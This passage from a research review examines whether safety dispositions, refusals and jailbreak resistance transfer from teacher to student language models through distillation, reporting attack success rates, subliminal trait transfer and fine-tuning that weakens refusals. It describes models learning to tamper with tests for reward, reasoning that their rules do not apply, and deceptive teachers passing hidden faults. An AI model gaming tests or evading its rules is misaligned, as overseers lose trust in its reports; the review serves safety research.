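Tang and colleagues obtained larger effects with on-policy distillation. They used a teacher with a preference for bears, passages of ordinary text as prompts, and a loss that covered every token in the vocabulary. Although they excluded any continuation that mentioned an animal, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia with OLMo and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired more of the preference than it did from a teacher with its own base model.

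Much of this signal was visible in the teacher's next-token predictions. The text didn't mention bears, but the teacher ranked words related to bears among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the unmodified model did, and training with this loss made the student do the same. When the researchers limited the loss to the ten most likely tokens and removed 43 animal names from it, transfer between models with the same base fell sharply but did not disappear. Transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, the only pair of different models tested this way, almost disappeared, so the preference had passed between them almost entirely through the names of animals.

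### How the conflicting results fit together

The number experiments differ most obviously in how many runs they included and how small an effect they could detect. Cloud and colleagues ran at least five students per pair of models and sampled their answers, while Tang and colleagues ran thousands of students and read the exact probability of each animal. If 14% of runs succeed, as between Pythia and OLMo, five independent runs would all fail 47% of the time. Even in a successful run, a gain of two or three points is easy to miss in sampled answers.

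The signal may also differ between small base models and large assistants. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn to match how often the teacher used each number. These sequences produced 40% to 92% of the transfer within one model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect. If a model that likes dogs overuses certain numbers, a different model may happen to respond to that simple signal in the same way. A pattern that depends on the order of the numbers is probably harder to transfer to a different model.

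*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as practically a random network when it generates the numbers. It argues that the student needs the teacher's starting weights to trace the numbers back to the same preference. Traits have passed between different models, which contradicts the strict form of this argument, but the effects were small, which is compatible with a weaker form.

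Models also differ in how well they transmit and acquire traits. Tang and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia-160M from different points in pretraining and found that the two abilities developed separately, so some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students. Pythia-160M also passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but learned little from any of them. A failed transfer between one pair of models, such as Qwen and Nemotron, therefore does not show that their architectures are incompatible.

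### Subtle meaning in ordinary prose

A teacher model with a preference for Japan might recommend green tea slightly more often than coffee and praise tidy rooms. A filter for the word "Japan" would miss this, but any model that has read enough to associate these choices with Japan can learn from them. Preferences have passed between model families through filtered natural-language text in two examples from 2026 that Tang and colleagues cite, one of them *Phantom Transfer*.

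When a model that loves owls generates numbers, the link between those numbers and owls seems to exist only inside the model. This matters for filtering, because a signal specific to one model could escape every reader, even one good enough to find subtle meaning in the data.

### Where a converted student stands

A converted student falls between the tested cases, because it keeps most of the teacher's weights but not its attention layers. No published experiment appears to have tested such a student for subliminal learning, so what follows is inference.

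The theorem fits best when a developer converts the base model and then distils the old assistant into it. The assistant is the base model plus the changes from post-training, and the student is the same base model with different attention layers. If the new layers closely reproduce the old ones, the copied weights affect the outputs in nearly the same way in both models. Where post-training mainly changed those weights, the dot product is again close to a square, and a small step should move the student's copied weights towards the assistant's. The guarantee fails where post-training changed attention or where the new layers respond differently. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises the theory as requiring a student that starts sufficiently close to the teacher, and nobody knows whether a converted student does.

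If the developer converts the finished assistant instead, the copied weights already contain much of what post-training added. Subliminal learning could then help only by restoring what the conversion damaged.

The experiments give some reason for optimism. Preferences transferred more readily between two Pythia models with the same starting weights than between unrelated models, even though the two had seen their data in different orders and drifted apart over a whole pretraining run. A converted student shares its teacher's *trained* weights, which should be a greater advantage. But small differences in training can weaken the effect considerably. When Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M from its original starting weights, with the data in the original order but on fewer GPUs, transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data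 orders.

The training method is another obstacle. Conversions usually update most of the student's weights with an adaptive optimizer. Tang and colleagues found no transfer when they fully fine-tuned students this way on numbers sampled from a teacher. Matching the teacher's probabilities gives the student more information, but their on-policy students all used LoRA, so those runs did not test full fine-tuning.

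A developer could test this directly with few resources by giving one copy of a base model a harmless preference, converting a second copy without that preference to the new architecture, and training the converted copy on number sequences generated by the first. Control students would train on numbers from a teacher without the preference. Repeating the test with an unconverted student and with a student built from a different base model would show how much of the trait transfer remains after conversion.

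### What the channel could carry for values

The most relevant experiment on values tested refusals. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model less likely to refuse by steering its internal activity. They then had it answer harmless prompts and trained a copy of the original model on up to 1,000 of the answers. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests.

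| Steering of the teacher | Llama-2-7B teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

At the strongest setting, the Qwen student's rate rose 61% as much as the teacher's, and the Llama student's rose 32% as much. However, the answers were ordinary prose and could have carried visible meaning, such as fewer warnings. The experiment also only weakened refusals, whereas a developer wants to strengthen them. Nobody has shown that a student can recover faded refusals from its teacher's harmless answers.

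Students may also pick up a subject without the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-haters 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which the crimson-lover's students named as a favourite in 65% of answers and the crimson-hater's students in only 3%. If values transferred the way the cat trait did, a student whose teacher avoids deception might learn only that deception is an important subject.

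Training a student on one trait can also strengthen similar traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how much training on one teacher's trait raised a student's preference for others, and found clusters of similar traits that rose together. This would do little harm if a student trained to be honest also became franker. It would matter more for a rule with a precise boundary, such as explaining how a poison works but not how to make it.

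A developer also cannot use the teacher's behaviour alone to predict what will transfer. Tang and colleagues taught teachers to like bears from documents that mentioned the preference either at the start or at the end. The two groups liked bears about equally, but the teachers that had read the preference at the start passed on much less of it. Two assistants with the same safety scores could also differ in how much they pass on if they were trained differently.

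Subliminal learning can at best supplement training on prompts that bring out a trusted value. It could matter more when the teacher has a fault the developer does not know about. If the converted student is close enough to its teacher, it could pick up that fault from data that look clean to every filter. Generating the data with a model from another base would block the hidden signal, but the student would no longer be trained on the teacher's own answers.

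## Whether resistance to adversarial inputs transfers

A student that refuses the same plain requests as its teacher may still comply with a jailbreak, a request rewritten to get past the refusal. Resisting jailbreaks is one form of adversarial robustness, the ability to keep the right behaviour when someone has altered an input to break it. Researchers first measured whether robustness passes from teacher to student in image classifiers, where the size of an alteration is easy to define.

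### Learning robustness from ordinary images

In the usual test, an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. A network's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly after a search for the most damaging change within that limit. A network with ordinary training can have a robust accuracy of zero. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy by teaching the network to label altered images correctly.

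Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, distilled robust classifiers into MobileNetV2, a small network. All the networks were convolutional, so the experiments did not involve a major architecture change. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes respectively.

| Teacher and dataset | Teacher | Student trained on ordinary images | Student trained on altered images |
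|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 21.7% | 50.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 1.3% | 27.6% |

The first student acquired most of its teacher's robustness without training on any altered images. Less robustness transferred from the more robust WideResNet, and almost none did on CIFAR-100. A student of another WideResNet classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images more accurately than its teacher (92.5% against 84.4%), but its robust accuracy was 5.5%, compared with the teacher's 45.8%.

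Two networks can agree on an image and differ in robustness. Suppose a classifier multiplies 1,000 pixel values by weights and adds up the results, and a positive total means "cat". A teacher and a student of this kind both give a photograph a score of 2. If every weight in the teacher has a size of 0.01, changing each pixel by 0.03 can lower its score by at most 0.3. If every weight in the student has a size of 0.1, changes of the same size can lower its score by 3, and its answer is no longer "cat". The effects of the larger weights can cancel out on ordinary images, so a student that matches its teacher's outputs on those images may still be less robust.

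Much less robustness transferred when the student also trained on the correct labels. When Goldblum and colleagues gave those labels only 5% of the weight in the loss, the ResNet18 teacher's student improved from 76.9% to 91.6% accuracy on ordinary images, but its robust accuracy fell from 38.2% to 9.7%.

### Adding altered images

The last column of the table comes from adversarially robust distillation (ARD). Leaving out the temperature and an optional term for the correct labels, its loss is

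$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(x+\delta),\,p(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the teacher, $q_\theta$ the student and $\delta$ the change, within the limit, that most increases the student's error. The student trains on the altered image, but its target is the teacher's prediction for the *original* image.

The choice of target and the choice of altered images both matter in this design. Using the teacher's prediction for the altered image as the target lowered both ordinary and robust accuracy. The alterations also have to expose the student's own weaknesses. When the researchers distilled in the usual way but added images altered to fool the teacher, the student's robust accuracy rose only from 38.2% to 38.3%.

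Most of the robustness came from training on altered images. A MobileNetV2 reached 46.9% through adversarial training with no teacher, 44.6% through ARD with a non-robust ResNet18 teacher, and 50.2% through ARD with a robust one. The robust teacher therefore added a few points over adversarial training alone. ARD and adversarial training each took about 41 hours on one graphics processor, compared with five for ordinary distillation.

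*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) replaces the correct labels with the robust teacher's probabilities throughout the loss, for both original and altered images. It reports that probabilities from non-robust models do not improve robustness. But a robust teacher does not always produce a robust student. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), students trained on clean images had robust accuracy of nearly 40% when the teacher had trained for 20 passes through its data, and 0% when the teacher had trained for 200. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute some failures to images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about these images, the student memorises noise, which eventually overwhelms what it has learned. The harm is smaller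 if the teacher is uncertain about them.

### When the architecture changes

In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether student networks pick up their teachers' weaknesses. They altered images to fool a ResNet50 and showed the successful ones to smaller ResNet18 networks. These images fooled a ResNet18 44.2% of the time if it had trained independently and 48% to 52% of the time if it had learned from the ResNet50. Distillation made no clear difference when the teacher was a vision transformer.

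Useful properties also transferred less well from a transformer teacher. A convolutional teacher that had learned to ignore colour changes gave the same answer for 92.5% of images after they were recoloured. A student trained without distillation did so for 71.3%, and a distilled student for 82.1%, although the distilled student had not trained on recoloured images. The gain was smaller when the teacher was a transformer. Ojha and colleagues conclude that these distillation methods cannot overcome the differences between the two architectures' built-in biases.

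Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, had more success by also matching slopes. Their method adds the term

$$\big\|\nabla_x L(q_\theta(x),y)-\nabla_x L(p(x),y)\big\|,$$

where $L$ is the classification error for the correct label $y$, and $\nabla_x$ measures how that error responds to each pixel. In the example of the two cat classifiers, this term would detect the larger weights. Training needs no altered images. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of up to 0.3% of a pixel's range.

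| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student without a teacher | Ordinary distillation | With matched slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer to ResNet18 | 24.6% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 32.7% |
| Robust ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 59.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 37.5% |
| Robust ResNet50 to vision transformer | 59.4% | 24.6% | – | 50.4% |

Ordinary distillation failed as badly between two ResNets as it did across architectures, so the change of architecture was not the main obstacle. Matching slopes worked in both directions. Compared with ordinary distillation, it lowered the first student's accuracy on ordinary images by nine points but did not lower that of the vision transformer, which was already pretrained.

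Shao and colleagues prove that a student that matches its teacher perfectly in this way is at least as robust as the teacher, provided both networks behave linearly around each image. Real students do not match their teachers perfectly. Some of the improvement also did not come from the teacher, since one transformer teacher had a robust accuracy of 0.0% under a stronger set of attacks and its student had 23.7%. The extra term probably also makes the student's responses smoother.

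Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed slightly the way pixels can. A developer could instead compare the teacher's and student's gradients with respect to the token embeddings, which a converted student normally copies from its teacher. This comparison is untested for refusals.

### Matching the structure of representations

Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, start from the hypothesis that robustness depends on how a network arranges inputs internally. Their method compares one layer of the teacher with one of the student on the same batch of images. If the rows of $U$ and $V$ are the two layers' centred responses to each image, the similarity is

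$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|V^\top U\|_F^2}{\|U^\top U\|_F\,\|V^\top V\|_F}.$$

The similarity between the two layers equals 1 when both place the images in the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall scale. The student trains on its own task while raising this similarity. The layers can have different widths, and the networks can even have different sets of classes.

The researchers trained the teachers to handle 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise and blur, on one dataset. They trained the students on clean images from a harder dataset and tested them on four other kinds of corruption. With teachers trained on CIFAR-10 and students on CIFAR-100, BIRD gave students on average 32.6% of the accuracy they could have gained by training on corrupted images, compared with 16.2% for the next best method. It also worked when the student was 25 times the size of its teacher. Across 432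 pairs of networks, the best single predictor of success was how useful the teacher's internal features remained under corruption.

These corruptions are accidental rather than chosen to defeat a particular network, so BIRD's results concern a weaker kind of robustness than Goldblum's. All the image networks were also convolutional. The evidence from language models is limited too. When GPT-2 models were trained to answer questions with a smaller GPT-2 as the teacher, adding BIRD clearly helped on one dataset, had mixed effects on a second and did nothing on a third. The version that Pogoncheff and Beyeler presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 also reports safer behaviour in language models from combining BIRD with direct preference optimization.

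*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that a model's internal structure matters for jailbreaks. It compares DPO with training that changes how a model organises moral concepts. In 36 comparisons covering nine kinds of attack and four models, training on moral concepts lowered the attack success rate 33 times, while DPO raised it 33 times. The experiment had no teacher model, so it does not show that one model can pass such a structure to another.

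### Students that learned refusals and became easier to break

For language models, the obvious approach is to train the student on a safer teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages and used LoRA to train three smaller assistants on them. They tested the assistants on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher's attack success rate was 3.1%.

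| Student | Before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase was within the variation between training runs, but the other two increases were not. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave nearly the same result, 19.8%. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion weights, also became less safe. All these models are transformers, so only the model family changed.

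Earlier experiments had shown that distillation on harmless prompts can weaken refusals, but here the prompts were the kind that should elicit refusals. Zhang and colleagues attributed much of the damage to the answers. Another model classified 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which were safe but engaged with the subject, for instance by discussing controversial history. A student may learn from boundary answers to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where the teacher stops. Removing these answers made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been before distillation, and more than halved the damage to Gemma.

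The remedy has a drawback for a developer who wants a faithful copy, because a student trained only on short refusals, without the boundary answers, may refuse questions that the teacher would answer carefully. The reported tests covered harmful prompts and school mathematics, so they would not show whether this happens. Mathematics scores fell with either set of answers. Llama's score fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the answers and to 61.5% after training on simple refusals alone.

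Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the students magnified small weaknesses in the teacher and forgot some of their earlier safety training. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. A student can learn its teacher's mistakes. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, a small language model picked up a deliberate spelling error, "tha" for "the", from its teacher. But Qwen's results in Swahili and Javanese, two languages missing from its training data, suggest that a student's attack success rate can also rise partly because the student has become better at answering. Qwen's replies in those languages became intelligible more often, and more of them were harmful.

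### Which prompts would pass on resistance

Resisting adversarial inputs is harder than refusing a single prompt, because the student must respond correctly to every version of a request that an attacker might find. If a student refuses 99% of all possible rewordings of a harmful request, someone who tries 100 of them at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and a deliberate search would do better. Training on plain requests and refusals doesn't constrain the student's responses to most of these rewordings, just as training on ordinary images doesn't constrain a model's responses to altered ones.

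The language-model counterpart of ARD is consistency training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give the jailbreak version of a harmful request the same answer it had given the plain version. They used only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in jailbreak form, which left 830 to 1,330 examples. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests included kinds of jailbreak absent from training.

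The researchers also tried to make the model's internal activity the same for both versions of the prompt. Averaged over two benchmarks, this left an attack success rate of 38.1%, compared with 5.7% for matching the answers. But the model answered 88.3% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 75.5%. Matching internal activity may therefore be the gentler method and matching answers the stronger one. (BIRD differs from both because it matches the arrangement of many inputs, not the activity for each one.)

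In a variant that resembles passing values to a successor, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Gemma 3 models on refusals written by Gemma 2. Compared with students trained on their own refusals, these students were sometimes better and sometimes worse at resisting jailbreaks, but they consistently scored lower on general knowledge. An older model in the same family can therefore supply the target answers, with some loss of ability in the student.

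The developer would pair each disguised request with the teacher's answer to the plain version, because a teacher that falls for the disguise could pass the same weakness on to the student. As with plain requests, the training set also needs harmless requests, similarly disguised, or the student may learn to ignore context that should change its answer. *Command-V* (2025) reports that after Llama-3.2-3B was trained on 10,000 disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, the attack success rate on new disguised prompts fell from 31.3% to 12.2%.

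A fixed collection of jailbreaks goes out of date as the student changes. ARD repeats its search for damaging alterations at every training step, against the current student. *MAGIC* (2026) does something similar for language models by training an attacking model alongside the defending one. The attacker rewrites 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts during training, so the defender keeps receiving new versions.

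### Jailbreaks against different architectures

There appears to be no controlled comparison of jailbreak resistance between a transformer assistant and a state-space or hybrid one. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from tests of 32 open models. Qwen3-Next, a hybrid with 80 billion weights, was the second safest overall. A Qwen3 transformer with 30 billion weights offers a rough comparison, since both were trained to reason before answering. When the attack was in the user's prompt, it succeeded 5.8% of the time against the hybrid and 2.0% against the transformer. When the attacker supplied the beginning of the model's reply, the rates were 10.5% for the hybrid and 15.2% for the transformer.

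The two models differ in size and training as well as architecture, so the researchers draw no firm conclusions about architecture. Training alone can make a large difference. Distillation on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised the success rate of attacks on one Llama transformer from 7.9% to 58.6% in one test with altered prompts.

A student with a new architecture may also have weaknesses that its teacher never had. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) studies attacks on the fixed-size state, using a Mamba model and a Pythia transformer of the same size trained on the same text. A pure transformer has no such state. Jailbreaks collected by testing a transformer teacher would therefore miss this kind of weakness, so the developer has to look for it in the student.

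## Whether distilled dispositions survive later capability training

After distilling a student, a developer usually trains it further in mathematics, programming or tool use. This training can be supervised, with the student imitating written answers, or reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the student's own answers when they pass a check. Either kind can change the student's dispositions, even if nothing in the training data concerns values.

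In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two safety-trained assistants for one pass through Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions, then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share rated 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers.

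### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) later compared Qwen2.5 transformers before and after training on mathematics or code. Supervised training raised the share of harmful answers by an average of about 25 percentage points across five sets of harmful requests, while RL that rewarded only correct answers or working code lowered it by about three. But these averages include models specialised in mathematics, which refused few harmful requests even before this training. The table shows the share of harmful answers on the largest set, which has 1,000 requests.

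| Starting model | Later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics | 62.6% | 38.0% |

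On these requests, the assistants lost a little safety under RL and much more under supervised training.

*RL's Razor* (2025) offers a reason why RL causes less forgetting than supervised training. The KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot, and RL reached the same performance on that task with a smaller divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting after supervised training. However, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate separately while distilling Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, and much less on whether the student or the teacher had written the text. Some of RL's apparent advantage may therefore come from smaller updates.

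Cho and colleagues also worked out when RL should leave safety alone. Their objective rewards success and subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best model under this objective gives each way of answering, $r$, a probability of

$$p^*(r) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability and $g(r)$ is the chance that the answer earns the reward. If the successful ways of answering are no more or less safe than the others, this reweighting does not change the average safety.

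The conclusion fails when misconduct earns more reward than honest work. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of programming tasks by tampering with the tests. Cheating always earns the reward, and honest work earns it half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of cheating rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and the model that maximizes the objective cheats about 60% of the time.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested RL of this kind. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI transformer, to have a character with five rules, which included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Part of this training was a form of distillation, because the model learned from answers it had written with the rules in its prompt. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The share of such requests that the original gpt-oss-20b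 answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with a trained character reached 60% in the same number of steps and had almost caught up after 120.

They also trained models in programming environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one benchmark rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with a trained character learned to cheat as well. Some effects of the character lasted, as these models still cheated less often than the original on text tasks unlike the programming environments. But a rule can remain in a model's reasoning after it stops controlling the model's behavior. In 92% of their harmful answers to the rewritten requests, the models with a trained character first reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original.

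Results for tool-use training are mixed. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that RL for answering questions with a search engine gradually weakens safety. The trained models could still turn a harmful request into a harmless query, but they were far more likely to run harmful searches when the prompt made them search before they could begin a refusal. Checking only for written refusals would miss these searches.

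Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found more persistence. Here safety meant care in carrying out legitimate requests, such as checking a patient's records before changing a dose. Plaut gave four transformers preference training for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gain remained. That figure is

$$\frac{\text{safety after both stages} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}{\text{safety after safety training only} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}.$$

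Plaut suggests that safety and helpfulness may overlap in this setting, so that a careful agent is already nearly as helpful as it can be. Refusing harmful requests has less in common with solving equations, so refusals may not survive mathematics training as well.

### Students that differed only after learning arithmetic

Most assistants learn to refuse in post-training. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether safety learned in pretraining lasts longer, and whether distillation can pass on that durability. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a small transformer. Its developers had rephrased moderately unsafe web pages in the pretraining data to add context, and had turned the worst pages into refusals and educational articles. The main student, SmolLM2-1.7B, is the standard version of the same model, trained without the rewritten text.

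The distillation prompts came from SafeLM's safety text. Every student also trained on ordinary instructions and safety examples. The researchers then fine-tuned each student for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The attack success rates below are averages over four sets of harmful requests. General ability is an average over four tests taken before the mathematics training.

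| Source of the model's safety | Attack success before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself, with safety post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2, safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from a teacher made safe in post-training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| SmolLM2, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |

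The two students distilled from SafeLM appeared almost equally safe before they were trained on arithmetic. After that training, the off-policy student complied with three times as many harmful requests. The on-policy student kept most of its safety, as well as the general ability that SafeLM lacks.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two students each open with a refusal 99.8% of the time. When they don't, one gives harmful help 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time. Their attack success rates are 0.18% and 0.06%, a difference too small to detect with a few hundred requests. Now suppose that fine-tuning on mathematics makes both open with a refusal only 83% of the time. The rates become 15.3% and 5.1%. The test before fine-tuning mainly measured how reliably the students opened with a refusal, so it gave little information about what they would do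 without one.

Shang and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of difference. Where the original SmolLM2 had written harmful words while continuing a harmful prompt, on-policy distillation made those words much less likely, almost as unlikely as in the safety-pretrained model. Off-policy distillation had a far weaker effect, and safety post-training had little. The off-policy student had trained only on text that SafeLM wrote, so it had less training in recovering from its own harmful passages. The published comparison shows five words selected because both on-policy distillation and safety pretraining strongly suppress them, so it illustrates this explanation more than it tests it.

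A teacher made safe in post-training may also be unable to correct a harmful reply once it has begun, which would explain why on-policy distillation from such a teacher did not help.

The on-policy student used reverse KL and the off-policy student used forward KL, so either the training text or the loss could account for part of the gap between them.

Durability also transferred to students from a different model family, though less well. These students were larger than SafeLM and had a different tokenizer, so Shang and colleagues used GOLD, which groups tokens that spell the same text. They also tried ULD, which compares sorted probabilities.

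| Student | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safety post-training only | 0.55% | 18.74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | On-policy from SafeLM, with ULD | 1.05% | 23.58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | On-policy from SafeLM, with GOLD | 1.70% | 11.57% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety post-training only | 0.47% | 16.66% |
| Llama-3-8B | On-policy from SafeLM, with GOLD | 0.44% | 11.86% |

Distilling with poorly matched vocabularies was worse than using no teacher. Even with GOLD, the gain was uneven, and on one of the four sets of requests the distilled 8-billion-weight student complied more often after fine-tuning than the student without a teacher (18% against 15%).

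The advantage also depended on harmless fine-tuning data. The researchers replaced some of the mathematics problems with harmful questions and answers, then tested the SmolLM2 students on other harmful requests. With 10% harmful data, the on-policy student complied with 51.0% of these requests and the student without a teacher with 57.4%. At 20%, the difference disappeared, while SafeLM itself complied with only 23.2%.

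All the language models in these experiments are transformers, so the Llama results show transfer across model families but not across architectures. They also come from a single teacher and a single pass through school mathematics, which is far less training than a successor would normally receive. For a developer who trusts an ordinary assistant, the most relevant row is the discouraging one, 15.82%, because that assistant probably acquired its values in post-training too. Distillation may copy the assistant's refusals without making them less fragile.

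### Abilities that a new student leaves behind

Later training can also restore something the teacher had only learned to suppress. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied this with abilities. Unlearning trains a model to stop showing an ability, but a little fine-tuning often brings it back.

The researchers trained a transformer with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model, the "oracle", on the English only. Then they trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, and both matched the oracle almost perfectly by the end of training.

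Finally, they trained all three on Korean for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and kept the result from the most effective rate. The student that started from the bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. Models with nearly identical outputs can therefore respond very differently to the same later training, because one still has the old ability in its weights.

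A developer doesn't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues next tested whether ordinary unlearning followed by distillation works as well. One unlearning method reduced a model's accuracy at multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while its accuracy at addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. They then distilled this model into one with random weights. The student relearned the removed ability much more slowly than its teacher, and in some of the experiments almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it. This protection is only relative, because even a model with no earlier training in multiplication and division reached 50% accuracy under the same attack, as one of the researchers notes in the comments on the LessWrong post *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

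Starting again from random weights cost about as many training steps as pretraining. To reduce this, the researchers damaged the teacher's weights and repaired them by distillation. The student's starting weights were

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ here sets its size and $\alpha$ controls how much of the teacher remains. More damage gave more protection and took longer to repair. The strongest setting matched the protection of retraining on filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation. The discussion on LessWrong puts the price of half that protection at about 30% of retraining, which one commenter considered far too expensive. The researchers replied that developers may have faster ways to distil. When they tried the method with light damage on Gemma-2-2B, a larger transformer, it made hazardous knowledge harder to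 restore but lowered the score on the MMLU exam by 4.88%.

The core experiments used students and teachers with identical architectures, so they did not test a state-space model. But a converted student copies most of the teacher's weights, so it more closely resembles the student that started from the bilingual model. It probably keeps abilities and tendencies that the teacher's post-training suppressed but did not remove, and later training could revive them. A student with random weights would inherit fewer of them, but training it would take nearly as much compute as a new pretraining run.

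It is unclear whether a model's goals behave like its knowledge of Korean or multiplication. In the same LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers says the results "weakly suggest" that aligned behaviour would transfer and might become more robust. The researcher is less sure about deeper properties, such as whether a model is scheming or has a misaligned goal, and worries that misalignment could appear during later RL.

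*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal post by one of the paper's authors, is more hopeful. It speculates that a new student of a deceptive teacher "learns what the teacher is pretending to be, not what it actually is". The argument rests partly on the claim that hidden traits do not pass between models with different starting weights, but Tang and colleagues have since found that some do. The paper's researchers had also seen leakage in a preliminary experiment, where they removed all examples of an ability from the distillation text but the student still acquired it from the teacher's predictions on similar harmless text.

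### Before or after capability training

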